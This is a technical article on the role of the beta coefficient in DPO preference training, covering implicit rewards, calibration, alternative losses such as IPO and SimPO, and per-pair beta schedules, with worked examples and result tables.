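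### Testing a DPO model as a reward model

RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, gives the model a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response and counts how often the chosen one scores higher. β does not affect this accuracy because it scales both implicit rewards equally, so a model can have high accuracy and badly scaled margins. The prompt offset also cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt, but differences in length do not. Qi and colleagues report accuracies of 70.6% for a conventional reward model trained on their selected tenth of SHP and 70.1% for one trained on all of it. Multiplying either model's rewards by ten would leave its accuracy unchanged.

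Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 500 pairs of responses from the Zephyr model, with GPT-4o supplying the labels. The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's label on 69.8% of pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. With 500 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the implicit reward's lead over the model trained on 555,000 pairs is uncertain. The pairs came from the dataset that DICE had built from its highest and lowest scores, so the implicit reward had scored the two responses in each pair far apart, which probably raised its agreement with GPT-4o.

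*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which DPO's implicit rewards generalized worse than separately trained reward models when the test data differed from the training data. One suggested cause is that implicit rewards rely more on superficial features of individual tokens. Chen and colleagues tested the model on its own responses, where it may do best, and they acknowledge that separate reward models do better on a wider range of tasks when they have plenty of data. Adjusting β after training can't close this gap because it doesn't change how the implicit rewards rank responses.

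### Scoring individual reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, whereas an outcome reward model scores the final answer. Lambert explains that training a process reward model normally requires a label for every step. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid this by training a model on whether final answers are correct. Because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, they can then score each step as β times the log-ratio of its tokens.

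They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β = 0.05. To choose among several solutions, they scored each one by its lowest step reward and picked the one with the highest score. β does not affect the choice, because it multiplies every step reward equally. The version trained with the DPO loss reached an average accuracy of 50.4% on the MATH benchmark, across three solution-writing models and samples of 4, 16 and 64 solutions. A competing method, which labels each step by sampling many continuations from it, reached 47.8%. Selecting solutions by the original Llama model's log-probabilities gave 45.8%.

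DPO training made the model better at judging solutions, but its accuracy at solving the problems itself fell from 45.2% to 25.8%.

β has a further role in their theory. Suppose an outcome reward r is fixed. The value of a partial solution is then

β · log E[exp(r/β)]

where the average runs over the reference model's possible continuations. As β grows, this approaches the average reward of the continuations, and as β shrinks, it approaches the highest reward among them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a value between the two could be more accurate than either. But suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1, a wrong one has a reward of 0, and only 1% of continuations succeed. The formula gives 0.02 at β = 1 and 0.77 at β = 0.05. At their setting, a nearly hopeless step could look promising.

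This dependence on β applies when models trained at different β learn the same outcome reward. Changing β when scoring with a finished model multiplies its outcome rewards and the values of its partial solutions by the same factor, so it doesn't move those values closer to the average or maximum outcome reward.

### Adding process rewards to an outcome reward

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) uses these rewards in reinforcement learning. Its method, PRIME, gives each mathematics solution an outcome reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, plus an implicit reward for each token. A separate reward model supplies the token rewards and keeps learning from the policy's latest solutions.

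β matters here because the method adds the two kinds of reward. Suppose the remaining tokens of a solution have log-ratios that total 8 nats above the baseline. At β = 0.05, the value Cui and colleagues use, they add 0.4 to the training signal. At β = 0.5 they would add 4, far more than the difference between a right and a wrong answer. This applies to their default version, which subtracts the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem but doesn't rescale the result. They also tested a version based on the GRPO algorithm, which divides the token rewards by their standard deviation. The standard deviation is proportional to β, so β cancels.

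Those calculations change β only when computing the rewards. If β also changes in the reward model's training loss, the token rewards may stay the same size, as in a converged run, or grow in proportion to β, as in a step-limited Adam run. PRIME updates its reward model throughout training and may fall anywhere between these two cases.

In PRIME, β affects only how the reward model learns and how large its rewards are. It doesn't penalize the policy for moving away from the reference, because Cui and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in all their experiments.

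After 240 steps, the default version averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% when the same algorithm used only the outcome reward. With GRPO, the averages were 37.8% and 36.1%, respectively. The comparison doesn't show whether 0.05 was the best β, because it didn't include other values.

When Cui and colleagues froze a trained reward model, it became less accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones as the policy changed, while reward models that they kept updating during training became more accurate. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) similarly reports that token-level implicit rewards can fit the training data well but often generalize poorly, because dividing one final result among many tokens gives a noisy signal.

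### Calibrating the margins on held-out pairs

Anyone who needs probabilities or thresholds can fit the scale after training. The following procedure is a derivation from the DPO loss, not a published experiment. Compute Δ for a set of labelled pairs that played no part in training or in choosing the checkpoint. Then find the number β′ that minimizes the average of

−log σ(β′Δ)

This is logistic regression with one coefficient and no intercept. The model and its ranking of responses stay fixed. The best β′ is finite and positive if the average Δ is positive and the model ranks at least one pair incorrectly. If it ranks every pair correctly, the best β′ is infinite and the test set is too small or too easy.

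At the optimum of the DPO loss on unlimited data, βΔ equals the log-odds of the preference, so β′ should equal the training β. A β′ above β means the margins are too small for the data, probably because training stopped too early. A β′ below β means the margins are too large, as happens when a model fits individual noisy labels too closely. Held-out pairs from a different source, with noisier labels, would also lower β′.

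Suppose a model has a margin of either +12 or −12 nats on every held-out pair and ranks 75% of the pairs correctly. The fitted β′ satisfies 12β′ = log 3, so β′ is about 0.092.

| Training β | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | β′/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 59% | 75% | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 75% | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 75% | 0.31 |

With 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error of β′ is about 0.006. A training β of 0.1 is therefore compatible with good calibration, but 0.03 and 0.3 are not. If several pairs share a prompt, resampling whole prompts gives a more reliable error estimate.

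β′ can also be read as a KL weight. A policy is optimal for its own implicit reward at any positive β, so the model in the example is the best policy for the reward β′ × log-ratio with a KL weight of β′. If it was trained at β = 0.03, it is as close to the reference as an optimal policy with about three times that KL weight. This reading takes its reward unit from the labels, with the noise scale set to 1.

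Adjusting β′ can correct the overall scale but not every error. To check the fit, one can group a second set of held-out pairs by the size of Δ and compare predicted with actual accuracy in each group. If predicted accuracy is too low for small margins and too high for large ones, no single β′ will fix both. Fitting a second coefficient on the difference in length between the two responses tests for length bias. A negative coefficient means the implicit reward overrates longer responses compared with the labels. Unlike β′, this correction can change which response ranks first.

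Xiao and colleagues use "calibrated" in a different sense. In Cal-DPO, an implicit reward is calibrated when the log-ratio of each response equals its true reward divided by β. This is stricter than matching preference probabilities, which still allows the prompt offset. Preference data doesn't contain true rewards, so they assign +1/2 to every preferred response and −1/2 to every rejected one. They add a squared penalty to the training loss that pulls the log-ratios towards 1/(2β) and −1/(2β). The loss also has a sigmoid term, which doesn't contain β.

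At β = 0.1 the targets are 5 and −5 nats, so Δ is 10 and βΔ is 1. At β = 0.5 they are 1 and −1, so Δ is 2 and βΔ is again 1. A model that met its targets would predict 73% agreement on every pair, even those on which 55% or 99% of annotators agree. It would be calibrated by Xiao and colleagues' definition, but its probabilities could still be wrong. Fitting β′ would correct only their average scale.

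Unlike rescaling, Cal-DPO discourages the policy from making the preferred response less likely, because it gives that response a positive target. In the paper's UltraFeedback experiment, the average reward of the preferred responses stayed positive and kept rising. Under standard DPO it became negative, and rescaling by a positive β′ after training can't change a reward's sign.

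## Using losses that give each role its own coefficient

Rescaling implicit rewards after training does not change the policy. Changing how β acts during training requires a different loss. Researchers have proposed several losses with extra coefficients, but each separates only some of β's roles.

### Removing beta from the size of the updates

Kruzhilov divides the DPO loss by β and shifts it so that it starts at zero:

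loss = (1/β) · log((1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2)

This is the centered softplus loss. For any positive β it has the same minimizer as standard DPO, because the two losses differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Its gradient with respect to Δ is −σ(−βΔ), which has size one half at the start of training for every β. β still determines how large the margin grows before the gradient fades, but it no longer multiplies the whole gradient.

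This removes the rise and fall of the final margin as β increases. In the single-pair calculation used earlier, the formula becomes

Δ + (e^(βΔ) − 1)/β = K

If every β gets the same amount of training, say K = 100, the margin ends at 44 nats for β = 0.01, 22 for β = 0.1 and 7.7 for β = 0.5. A larger β now always gives a smaller margin, at least in this simplified model.

As β approaches zero, the standard loss approaches a constant and training stops. The centered softplus loss instead approaches the linear function −Δ/2. Its gradient then does not shrink, even for pairs with very large margins, and the loss has no lower bound, so only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the policy moves. Kruzhilov trained with this linear loss on HelpSteer3 using AdamW and found it less stable than any run with a positive β.

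Switching losses requires a new learning rate under plain SGD. The new gradient is the old one divided by β, so the two losses give the same step when

lr_norm = β · lr_standard

Under SGD, dividing the DPO loss by β to remove its prefactor requires multiplying the learning rate by β, so a learning rate of 0.0002 at β = 0.01 becomes 0.000002. Any gradient clipping limit has to be divided by β, and so does the weight of any supervised loss added to the DPO loss. Under Adam, the learning rate should stay the same, because Adam already cancels the prefactor at ordinary values of β. Applying the SGD conversion to Adam would make the steps a hundred times too small at β = 0.01.

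Kruzhilov tested the SGD conversion on HelpSteer3 at β = 0.01, with eight seeds for each loss:

| Measure | Standard DPO | Centered softplus | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 54.7% | 55.5% | 0.63 |
| IFEval, prompts followed in full | 80.1% | 81.2% | 0.11 |
| IFEval, single instructions followed | 86.2% | 87.0% | 0.08 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Kruzhilov points out that eight seeds can't rule out a small systematic effect, but there is no mathematical reason to expect one, because at matched rates the two losses produce the same updates apart from rounding. The new loss makes β and the learning rate easier to control, but it doesn't produce better models than a well-tuned standard run.

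The centered softplus loss also makes some experiments easier to interpret. The two UltraFeedback runs with overlapping loss curves differed in both β and learning rate. Under the centered softplus loss, both learning rates convert to 0.00001, so the runs differ only in β. When Kruzhilov trained them with this loss, the length-controlled win rates were 49.4% at β = 0.01 and 63.4% at β = 0.02, within about a point of the standard runs. In a shorter comparison with one seed, the final training losses were −17.5 and −9.0, although the standard loss curves had overlapped.

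The new loss is only partly comparable across β, although Kruzhilov concludes that it is comparable. It separates runs with the same u, because their losses are then proportional to 1/β, but runs with different margins can still have the same loss. The loss can't fall below −log(2)/β, which is −1.39 at β = 0.5. A pair with a margin of 100 nats has that loss at β = 0.5, and so does a pair with a margin of only 3 nats at β = 0.1. Comparing runs therefore still requires a pair loss with one fixed β.

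The centered softplus loss does not change β's statistical roles. β is still the ratio of the KL weight to the preference-noise scale, and it still sets the unit of the implicit reward.

### Separate coefficients for the policy and the reference

The log-ratio margin is a difference between two gaps. Let a be the policy's log-probability for the preferred response minus its log-probability for the rejected one, and let b be the same gap under the reference, so that Δ = a − b. DPO multiplies both gaps by β. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, gives the reference its own coefficient, γ:

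loss = −log σ(βa − γb)

Setting γ = β restores standard DPO. To argue for separating them, Cho compares two reference models that rank all responses identically, although the second is more confident. If the second is proportional to the square of the first, every gap b doubles. Cho argues that training should lead to roughly the same policy with either reference, since the ranking is the same, but standard DPO has no setting that adjusts for the difference in confidence.

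The optimum shows what goes wrong. If the annotators' log-odds for the preferred response are L, an unrestricted policy ends with

a = (L + γb)/β

The table shows this for a pair with L = 1 and β = 0.1. The reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is 10 nats higher than for the chosen one in the first row and, after sharpening, 20 nats higher in the second.

| Reference gap b | Final policy gap with γ = 0.1 (standard DPO) | With γ = 0.05 | With γ = 0 |
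|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| −20 | −10 | 0 | 10 |

With standard DPO, the policy trained from the sharper reference still makes the rejected response about 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one. The labels contribute the same 10 nats in both rows, but the policy inherits all of the reference's overconfidence. Halving γ exactly cancels the sharpening, so the second row then matches the standard DPO result in the first. At γ = 0, the loss no longer depends on the reference, which serves only as the starting point of training.

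Separating the coefficients also changes the first updates. A policy that starts as a copy of its reference has a = b, so the number inside the sigmoid starts at (β − γ)b. In standard DPO it starts at zero, which gives every pair the same initial gradient weight. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a pair that the reference ranks wrongly by 20 nats starts with 2.7 times the gradient weight of one it ranks correctly by 20 nats.

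Cho also claims that standard DPO starts with a loss close to zero and so learns very little, mostly from pairs that the reference already ranks correctly. This is true of the hinge loss that Cho analyzes, max(0, γb − βa), which is exactly zero at the start when γ = β. DPO's logistic loss instead starts at log 2, where the gradient with respect to the margin is the same size for every pair.

Cho introduces γ directly into the loss, but it also has a derivation like DPO's. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the KL divergence is a cross-entropy minus an entropy. The cross-entropy measures how unlikely the policy's responses are under the reference, and the entropy measures how varied they are. Keeping the weight β on the cross-entropy and putting a weight αβ on the entropy leads to

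loss = −log σ(αβa − βb)

This loss is the same as Cho's, written with different symbols. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref^(1/α) · exp(r/(αβ)), so α determines how sharply the policy reproduces the reference. Omura and colleagues set α below 1 to make the policy less varied, which sharpens the reference. Correcting an overconfident reference requires an α above 1.

In both versions, the coefficient on the policy's gap still sets the sharpness of the sigmoid and multiplies the gradient. The two parts of the KL divergence have different weights, so there is no longer a single KL weight.

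Setting the reference's coefficient to zero may reduce it too much. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B with DPO and with two losses based on other definitions of the implicit reward, and DPO did best. One of the alternatives needed a large β, probably because higher entropy helped prevent degenerate output. Liu and colleagues infer from the models' probabilities for the end-of-response token that DPO's constraint towards the reference helps keep the model's behaviour stable.

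### Adding a margin with its own coefficient

Standard DPO treats "slightly better" and "much better" as the same label. When annotators record the strength of a preference, the loss can require a larger implicit reward margin for stronger ones:

loss = −log σ(βΔ − κ · m(k))

Here k is the recorded strength, m(k) turns it into a number, and κ is a separate coefficient. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser use m(k) = k by default.

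The effect of κ depends on β because κ is in implicit reward units. A pair meets its margin when Δ exceeds κ · m(k)/β. With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this threshold is 5 nats for a preference of strength 1 and 15 nats for one of strength 3. Doubling β halves both thresholds, so keeping them fixed in nats requires doubling κ as well. β also still multiplies the gradient.

The margin doesn't give a pair with a single label a finite optimum either, because the loss keeps falling after the pair's reward difference exceeds the margin.

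Khorasani and colleagues add a further scale q, which depends on the prompt and represents how uncertain its labels are. They compare two places to put it:

| Number inside the sigmoid | Margin Δ needed to clear the threshold | Needed when q = 2, κ · m(k) = 0.5 and β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| βΔ/q − κ · m(k) | κ · m(k) · q/β | 10 nats |
| (βΔ − κ · m(k))/q | κ · m(k)/β | 5 nats |

The first version requires larger log-ratio margins for uncertain prompts. In the second, q does not change the threshold and only makes the loss less sensitive near it.

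Known margins can also help determine the scale of the reward, which preference labels alone don't fix. Suppose the same two responses appear in two comparisons with strengths 1 and 3. In the second version, the numbers inside the sigmoid differ by 2κ/q whatever the rewards are, so knowing both numbers would reveal q. Khorasani and colleagues prove that the scale is identifiable unless all the margins for a prompt can be written as differences between values attached to the individual responses. The margin of a single comparison can always be written this way, so it can't identify the scale, and most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses. The labels also don't reveal the numbers inside the sigmoid directly. The researchers therefore train one small network to predict q for all prompts, restrict q to values between 0.5 and 2, and warn that the network's output may reflect sources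 of error other than disagreement between annotators.

The full method combines margins, the learned scale and length normalization. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 16.4% for DPO. Since the two methods differ in three ways, we can't tell from this result how much the separate margin coefficient contributed.

### Regressing on a reward with a known scale

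If a reward model has already scored the responses, the loss can use the size of the score difference as well as its sign. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, train the policy to make βΔ match η · δ, where δ is the difference between the two scores and η is a separate coefficient. Both distance measures they consider reach their minimum at

Δ = (η/β) · δ

The target is therefore η/β nats per point of reward difference. With η = 1 and β = 0.1, a difference of 2 points gives a target of 20 nats.

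The optimal policy for a known reward has Δ = δ/λ, so β/η in this target is the KL weight λ. In standard DPO, β sets only the ratio λ/s, but here the reward has its own unit, so a developer can choose λ directly. The team in the earlier example had a noise scale of 2 points and was willing to give up 0.2 points of reward to save one nat of KL divergence. Setting η = 1/s = 0.5 and β = 0.1 matches both values and gives a reward difference of 2 points a target of 10 nats.

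One of the two distances is half the squared difference, ½(βΔ − ηδ)². The other turns βΔ and ηδ into preference probabilities with the sigmoid and takes the KL divergence between them. Its gradient with respect to Δ is

β · (σ(βΔ) − σ(ηδ))

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* gives the same expression, up to its sign. β still appears in front, so the target depends only on the ratio of the coefficients but the size of the updates does not. The table shows this for a score difference of 2 points:

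| β | η | Target Δ | Size of the first gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 nats | 0.023 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 10 nats | 0.076 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 20 nats | 0.038 |

Doubling both coefficients leaves the target unchanged but more than triples the first gradient. Dividing the loss by β would remove the prefactor here too.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues show that the loss with the KL-based distance reduces to standard DPO if the target ηδ is infinite, and to label-smoothed DPO if ηδ is the same finite number for every pair. A finite score difference therefore avoids the unlimited margins that unanimous labels cause in DPO. However, the target's accuracy depends on the reward model that produces the scores. If that model learned its scores from preference labels under the Bradley-Terry model, the noise in those labels sets the unit of the scores, and λ is again a KL weight relative to that noise.

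A method can also take its target from measured preferences. *iREPO* (2024) uses a squared loss to fit the implicit reward margin to the log-odds of the preference between two responses. If 73% of annotators prefer one response, the target is 1 in reward units, or a log-ratio margin of 10 nats at β = 0.1. DPO would have the same optimum if it were trained on that percentage. The log-odds already have a scale, so there is no η to choose.

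Adding a coefficient can also change what β means. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), Viano, Zhou and colleagues combine preference labels with ratings of the responses and use a second coefficient, β₁, for the ratings. In their analysis, the KL weight of the trained policy is

β · β₁/(β + β₁)

which is smaller than either coefficient. With both at 0.1, it is 0.05. Only when β₁ is very large, so that the ratings hardly count, does β keep its usual meaning as the KL weight.

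### The same number in IPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO

Trainers often offer several losses with a single field for β. The same number can mean quite different things in each of them.

IPO replaces the logistic curve with a squared loss, (Δ − 1/(2β))². The target margin is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 1 nat at β = 0.5. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward behind this target as the probability that a response beats another one sampled from the reference. If the reference produces two responses equally often and annotators always prefer the first, the first has a reward of 0.75 and the second 0.25, counting a response against itself as a tie. Dividing the gap of 0.5 by the KL weight β gives the target, 1/(2β). IPO's β is therefore a KL weight for a reward measured in win probability, a unit that doesn't depend on how noisy the labels are assumed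 to be.

When annotators disagree, IPO's optimum shrinks to (2p − 1)/(2β), where p is the share of them who prefer the first response. For p = 73% and β = 0.1, this is 2.3 nats, compared with 10 nats for DPO at the same β.

IPO's first gradient, of size 1/β, grows as β shrinks, unlike DPO's. But this depends on how the loss is written, and papers write it in at least three ways:

| IPO loss | Target Δ at β = 0.1 | First gradient at β = 0.1 | Effect of a smaller β on the first gradient |
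|---|---|---|---|
| (Δ − 1/(2β))² | 5 nats | 10 | Larger |
| (βΔ − 1/2)² | 5 nats | 0.1 | Smaller |
| (βΔ − 1)² | 10 nats | 0.2 | Smaller |

Hu and colleagues use the first form, as do Sun, Zhang and colleagues. *iREPO* uses the second, and *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the third. The second form is the first multiplied by β², so the two have the same minimizer but need different learning rates under SGD. In the third, β has to be twice as large as in the other two to give the same target.

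SimPO's loss is −log σ(βd − κ), where d is the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token and κ is a constant margin that most papers write as γ. Cho notes that this corresponds to removing the reference term and adding a constant. β sets the sharpness of the sigmoid, and the ratio κ/β sets the target for d. β can't be a KL weight, because the loss contains no reference distribution. With β = 5 and κ = 1.5, a pair clears the margin when d exceeds 0.3, meaning the preferred response's tokens are on average about 35% more likely than the rejected one's. Raising β to 10 without changing κ lowers that threshold to about 16%. Kruzhilov points out that β still multiplies the gradient.

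Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model but divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses this loss with β = 5. This is fifty times the common default of 0.1, but it multiplies a much smaller quantity. If both responses have 100 tokens, the loss is the same as standard DPO at β = 5/100 = 0.05. If both have 500 tokens, it matches β = 0.01.

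When the preferred and rejected responses differ in length, no standard β reproduces the length-normalized loss. If the preferred response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 400, length normalization makes one nat of log-ratio count four times as much in the preferred response. Khorasani and colleagues use a separate coefficient for the length-normalized version of their method, and they warn that calibrating it against the ordinary β doesn't imply equal KL regularization.

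β can also weight a different penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward with another function, which turns the KL penalty into a mixture of the KL and χ² divergences. The χ² part penalizes responses that are rare under the reference more heavily, so a β tuned for DPO has no reason to suit their method.

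### How much regularization a given beta provides

Tang and colleagues compare losses of the form f(βΔ), which include the logistic loss of DPO, the squared loss of IPO and a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βΔ). Near Δ = 0, a smooth loss is approximately

f(0) + f′(0) · βΔ + ½ f″(0) · β²Δ²

The middle term pushes the margin up, and the last one pulls the policy back towards the reference. Their balance depends on β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. This ratio is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss in the paper's notation, so DPO needs about twice the β for the same regularization. If IPO is written as (Δ − 1/(2β))², DPO needs about four times the β. With β values that far apart, the optima for the pair with 73% agreement are close, at 9.2 nats for IPO with β = 0.025 and 10 nats for DPO with β = 0.1.

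The difference grows as the policy moves further from the reference. The hinge loss has to be judged there because its second derivative at zero is 0. On a pair with unanimous labels, the logistic loss keeps pushing the margin Δ up with a weakening gradient. The hinge loss stops pushing once Δ reaches 1/β, and the squared loss pulls Δ back if it goes past that value. Tang and colleagues therefore say that DPO needs a higher β than the hinge or squared loss for the same regularization.

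They tested this on a summarization task, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. They trained with each loss at a wide range of β values for 20,000 steps and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. The squared loss did best at a β of about 1, while the logistic loss and most others peaked at around 10. However, as KL divergence from the reference increased, the win rate rose and then fell in much the same way across losses, with similar peaks at similar divergences. In another summarization test, judged by the language model PaLM 2, all the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1. Choosing β well mattered more than choosing the loss, but how much β had to change between losses depended on the evaluation.

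These losses also use a different regularizer, the average of Δ² over responses in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence depends on responses that the policy generates. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the reference and the data distribution are both mixtures of three bell curves, and training can only shift the reference sideways by an amount c. Both penalties are zero at c = 0, but the Δ² penalty has other local minima far from there. Gradient descent can settle in one of these, so lowering the Δ² penalty need not lower the KL divergence.

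In their language-model runs, the offline penalty and the KL divergence rose together at large β, where the policy stayed near the reference. At small β, the penalty grew quickly and was a poor guide to the KL divergence. Extra coefficients don't change this when the model trains only on responses collected beforehand. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also describe an online version of their loss, which samples new responses from the current model at every training step.

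The table shows what doubling β does when every other coefficient stays fixed. The last column applies to plain gradient descent. Adam largely cancels the changes in that column when β multiplies the whole gradient.

| Loss | Unit of β | Effect of doubling β on the target | Effect on the first gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Log-odds per nat of Δ | Optimal Δ halves | Doubles |
| Centered softplus | Log-odds per nat of Δ | Optimal Δ halves | None |
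| Separate policy and reference coefficients | Log-odds per nat of the policy's gap | The policy's optimal gap halves, including the part inherited from the reference | Depends on how the reference ranks the pair |
| DPO with a strength margin | Log-odds per nat of Δ | The Δ needed to clear the margin halves | Doubles |
| Reward-aware preference optimization | Scaled reward (η times the score) per nat of Δ | Target Δ halves | Doubles |
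| IPO, as (Δ − 1/(2β))² | Win probability per nat of Δ | Target Δ halves | Halves |
| SimPO | Log-odds per nat of average log-probability per token | Target gap per token halves | Doubles for pairs with equal average log-probabilities |
| Length-normalized DPO | Log-odds per nat of average log-ratio per token | Optimal margin per token halves | Doubles |

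## Changing beta for each pair, during training or after it

The losses described so far use the same coefficients for every pair throughout training. Other methods vary β between pairs or batches, or change its effect after training. Their papers usually describe this as adjusting the KL penalty, which is only partly right.

### What a separate beta for each pair means

If pair i has its own β_i, an unrestricted policy that reaches the optimum satisfies β_iΔ_i = log-odds of the preference. Take two pairs on different prompts, each with 73% agreement and so log-odds of 1:

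| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| β_i | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Optimal Δ | 20 nats | 5 nats |
| Size of the first gradient | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Noise scale, if the KL weight is 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reward gap this implies | 2 | 0.5 |

Annotators agree equally often on both pairs, but the trained policy's margin is four times as large on pair 1. Because β = λ/s, using these two values of β with the same KL weight λ is equivalent to assuming that the labels on pair 1 are four times as noisy. Under that assumption, the same 73% agreement implies a larger reward gap on pair 1.

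β_i is also a gradient weight. Pair 2 starts with four times the gradient of pair 1, and at equal margins it keeps the larger gradient until about 12 nats. As with a shared β, Adam doesn't remove differences in weight between pairs. With a single label per pair there is no finite target, so β_i acts only through the gradient.

Reading β_i as a KL weight is harder, because the KL divergence is defined over the whole distribution of responses to a prompt. If all pairs for a prompt share one β, that β can be the prompt's KL weight. If they don't, there may be no policy that meets every target margin. Suppose responses X, Y and Z have rewards 2, 1 and 0. With β = 0.1 for every pair, the target margins are 10 nats for X over Y, 10 for Y over Z and 20 for X over Z. These are consistent, because the first two add up to the third. Raising β to 0.2 for only the X and Y pair lowers its target to 5,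 so the first two targets add up to 15 instead of 20. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the loss is lowest at margins of about 5.4, 11.7 and 17.2 nats. The margins for X over Y and Y over Z now differ even though both reward gaps are 1, and no single KL weight can produce that from these rewards.

### Beta from the batch's own margins

Wu and colleagues developed β-DPO after finding that the best β depended on the data. On dialogue pairs from HH-RLHF with similar responses, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected responses with a weaker model's output, a larger β helped. They argue that close pairs are informative and call for large updates, while easy pairs lead to overfitting. Easy pairs may also benefit from a larger β because they have larger log-odds and, by the formula for the optimum,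 need a larger β to end at the same margin in nats.

At each training step, β-DPO does the following:

1. Compute M = β₀Δ for every pair in the batch, where β₀ is a base value, usually 0.1.
2. Update M₀, a running average of M over recent batches.
3. Sample 80% of the pairs, favouring those with M close to M₀.
4. Set β = β₀ · [1 + α · (average M − M₀)] for the whole batch, where α controls the strength of the adjustment.
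5. Take an ordinary DPO step with this β.

The base value β₀ appears twice in the formula, once in M and once in front of the bracket. Suppose a batch's average Δ is 20 nats above the running average and α is 0.6. With β₀ = 0.1, β rises by 0.12 to 0.22. With β₀ = 0.2, it rises by 0.48 to 0.68. Doubling β₀ therefore quadruples the adjustment, and an α tuned at one base value doesn't carry over to another.

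As written, the formula also gives a negative β when the average M is more than 1/α below M₀. The loss would then favour the rejected responses, so an implementation needs a lower limit on β. Negative values would be more common if each pair had its own β, because the average of 64 independent pairs varies only an eighth as much as a single pair. Wu and colleagues found that setting β per pair worked badly, which they attribute to outliers. On a dataset with 40% easy pairs, the win rate was 29.2% for DPO, 34.9% with a β for each batch and 16.8% with one for each pair.

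M₀ follows the margins as they grow, so β stays near β₀ on average. The rule therefore mainly changes how much each batch counts and has little effect on the average strength of the penalty. Adam preserves most of the difference in weight between batches because its running average of squared gradients covers many batches.

Wu and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately on HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge:

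| Method | Win rate, 410 million parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| Changing β only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Filtering only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| Both | 30.2% | 57.1% |

Filtering accounts for most of the gain in the smaller model, while changing β accounts for most of it in the larger one. Differences of two or three points are hard to interpret, though. When Wu and colleagues replaced the running average M₀ with constants from 0 to 10, the larger model's win rate varied between 53.2% and 56.8% with no clear trend.

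They also tried taking the reward gap from a separate reward model, which removes the circular dependence on β. With SimPO as the loss, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 53.7% to 54.9% when β was set for each batch, but fell to 49.1% when β was set for each pair.

These experiments compare win rates without matching KL divergence or step size. A useful control would be to train again with the β values recorded from a β-DPO run, assigned to batches in random order. If the gain remained, the link between β and the margin would not be its cause.

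### Beta from a language model's judgement

In SP²DPO, He and colleagues fix each pair's β_i before training. Three language models examine each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs with three differently worded prompts. Each answer gives the main type of difference between the responses, such as safety or style, the size of the difference, and the model's confidence that the difference is real and the label justified. Size and confidence range from 0 to 1. For each model, the procedure multiplies size by confidence, takes the median g over the three prompts and sets β = 0.03 + 0.27g. It then averages the three models' values. The type of difference doesn't enter the formula.

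He and colleagues removed duplicate prompts, so each prompt has one pair and one β. Their schedule can therefore be read as setting a KL weight for each prompt, without the conflict between X, Y and Z.

The aim is for large, clear differences to shape the model more than small or doubtful ones. Suppose a safety pair has a size and confidence of 0.9, and a style pair has a size of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.5. Their β values are 0.25 and 0.057, so the safety pair's gradient starts 4.4 times as large. But it falls to a tenth of its starting value when the pair's margin reaches about 12 nats, while the style pair's gradient falls to a tenth only at about 52 nats. In a long training run, the style pair could end up with the larger margin, which is the opposite of the aim.

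Confidence in a pair's label is a reasonable basis for setting β, since a more reliable label has a smaller noise scale. Setting β by the size of the quality difference is harder to justify, because a large difference already raises the log-odds, and raising β as well shrinks the resulting margin.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The random schedule draws each β_i uniformly between 0.03 and 0.3.

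| Model | Before training | Random β_i | Best constant β | SP²DPO, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.81 | 6.02 | 7.45 | 6.82 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.96 | 39.35 | 41.08 | 41.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.65 | 32.02 | 34.80 | 34.19 |

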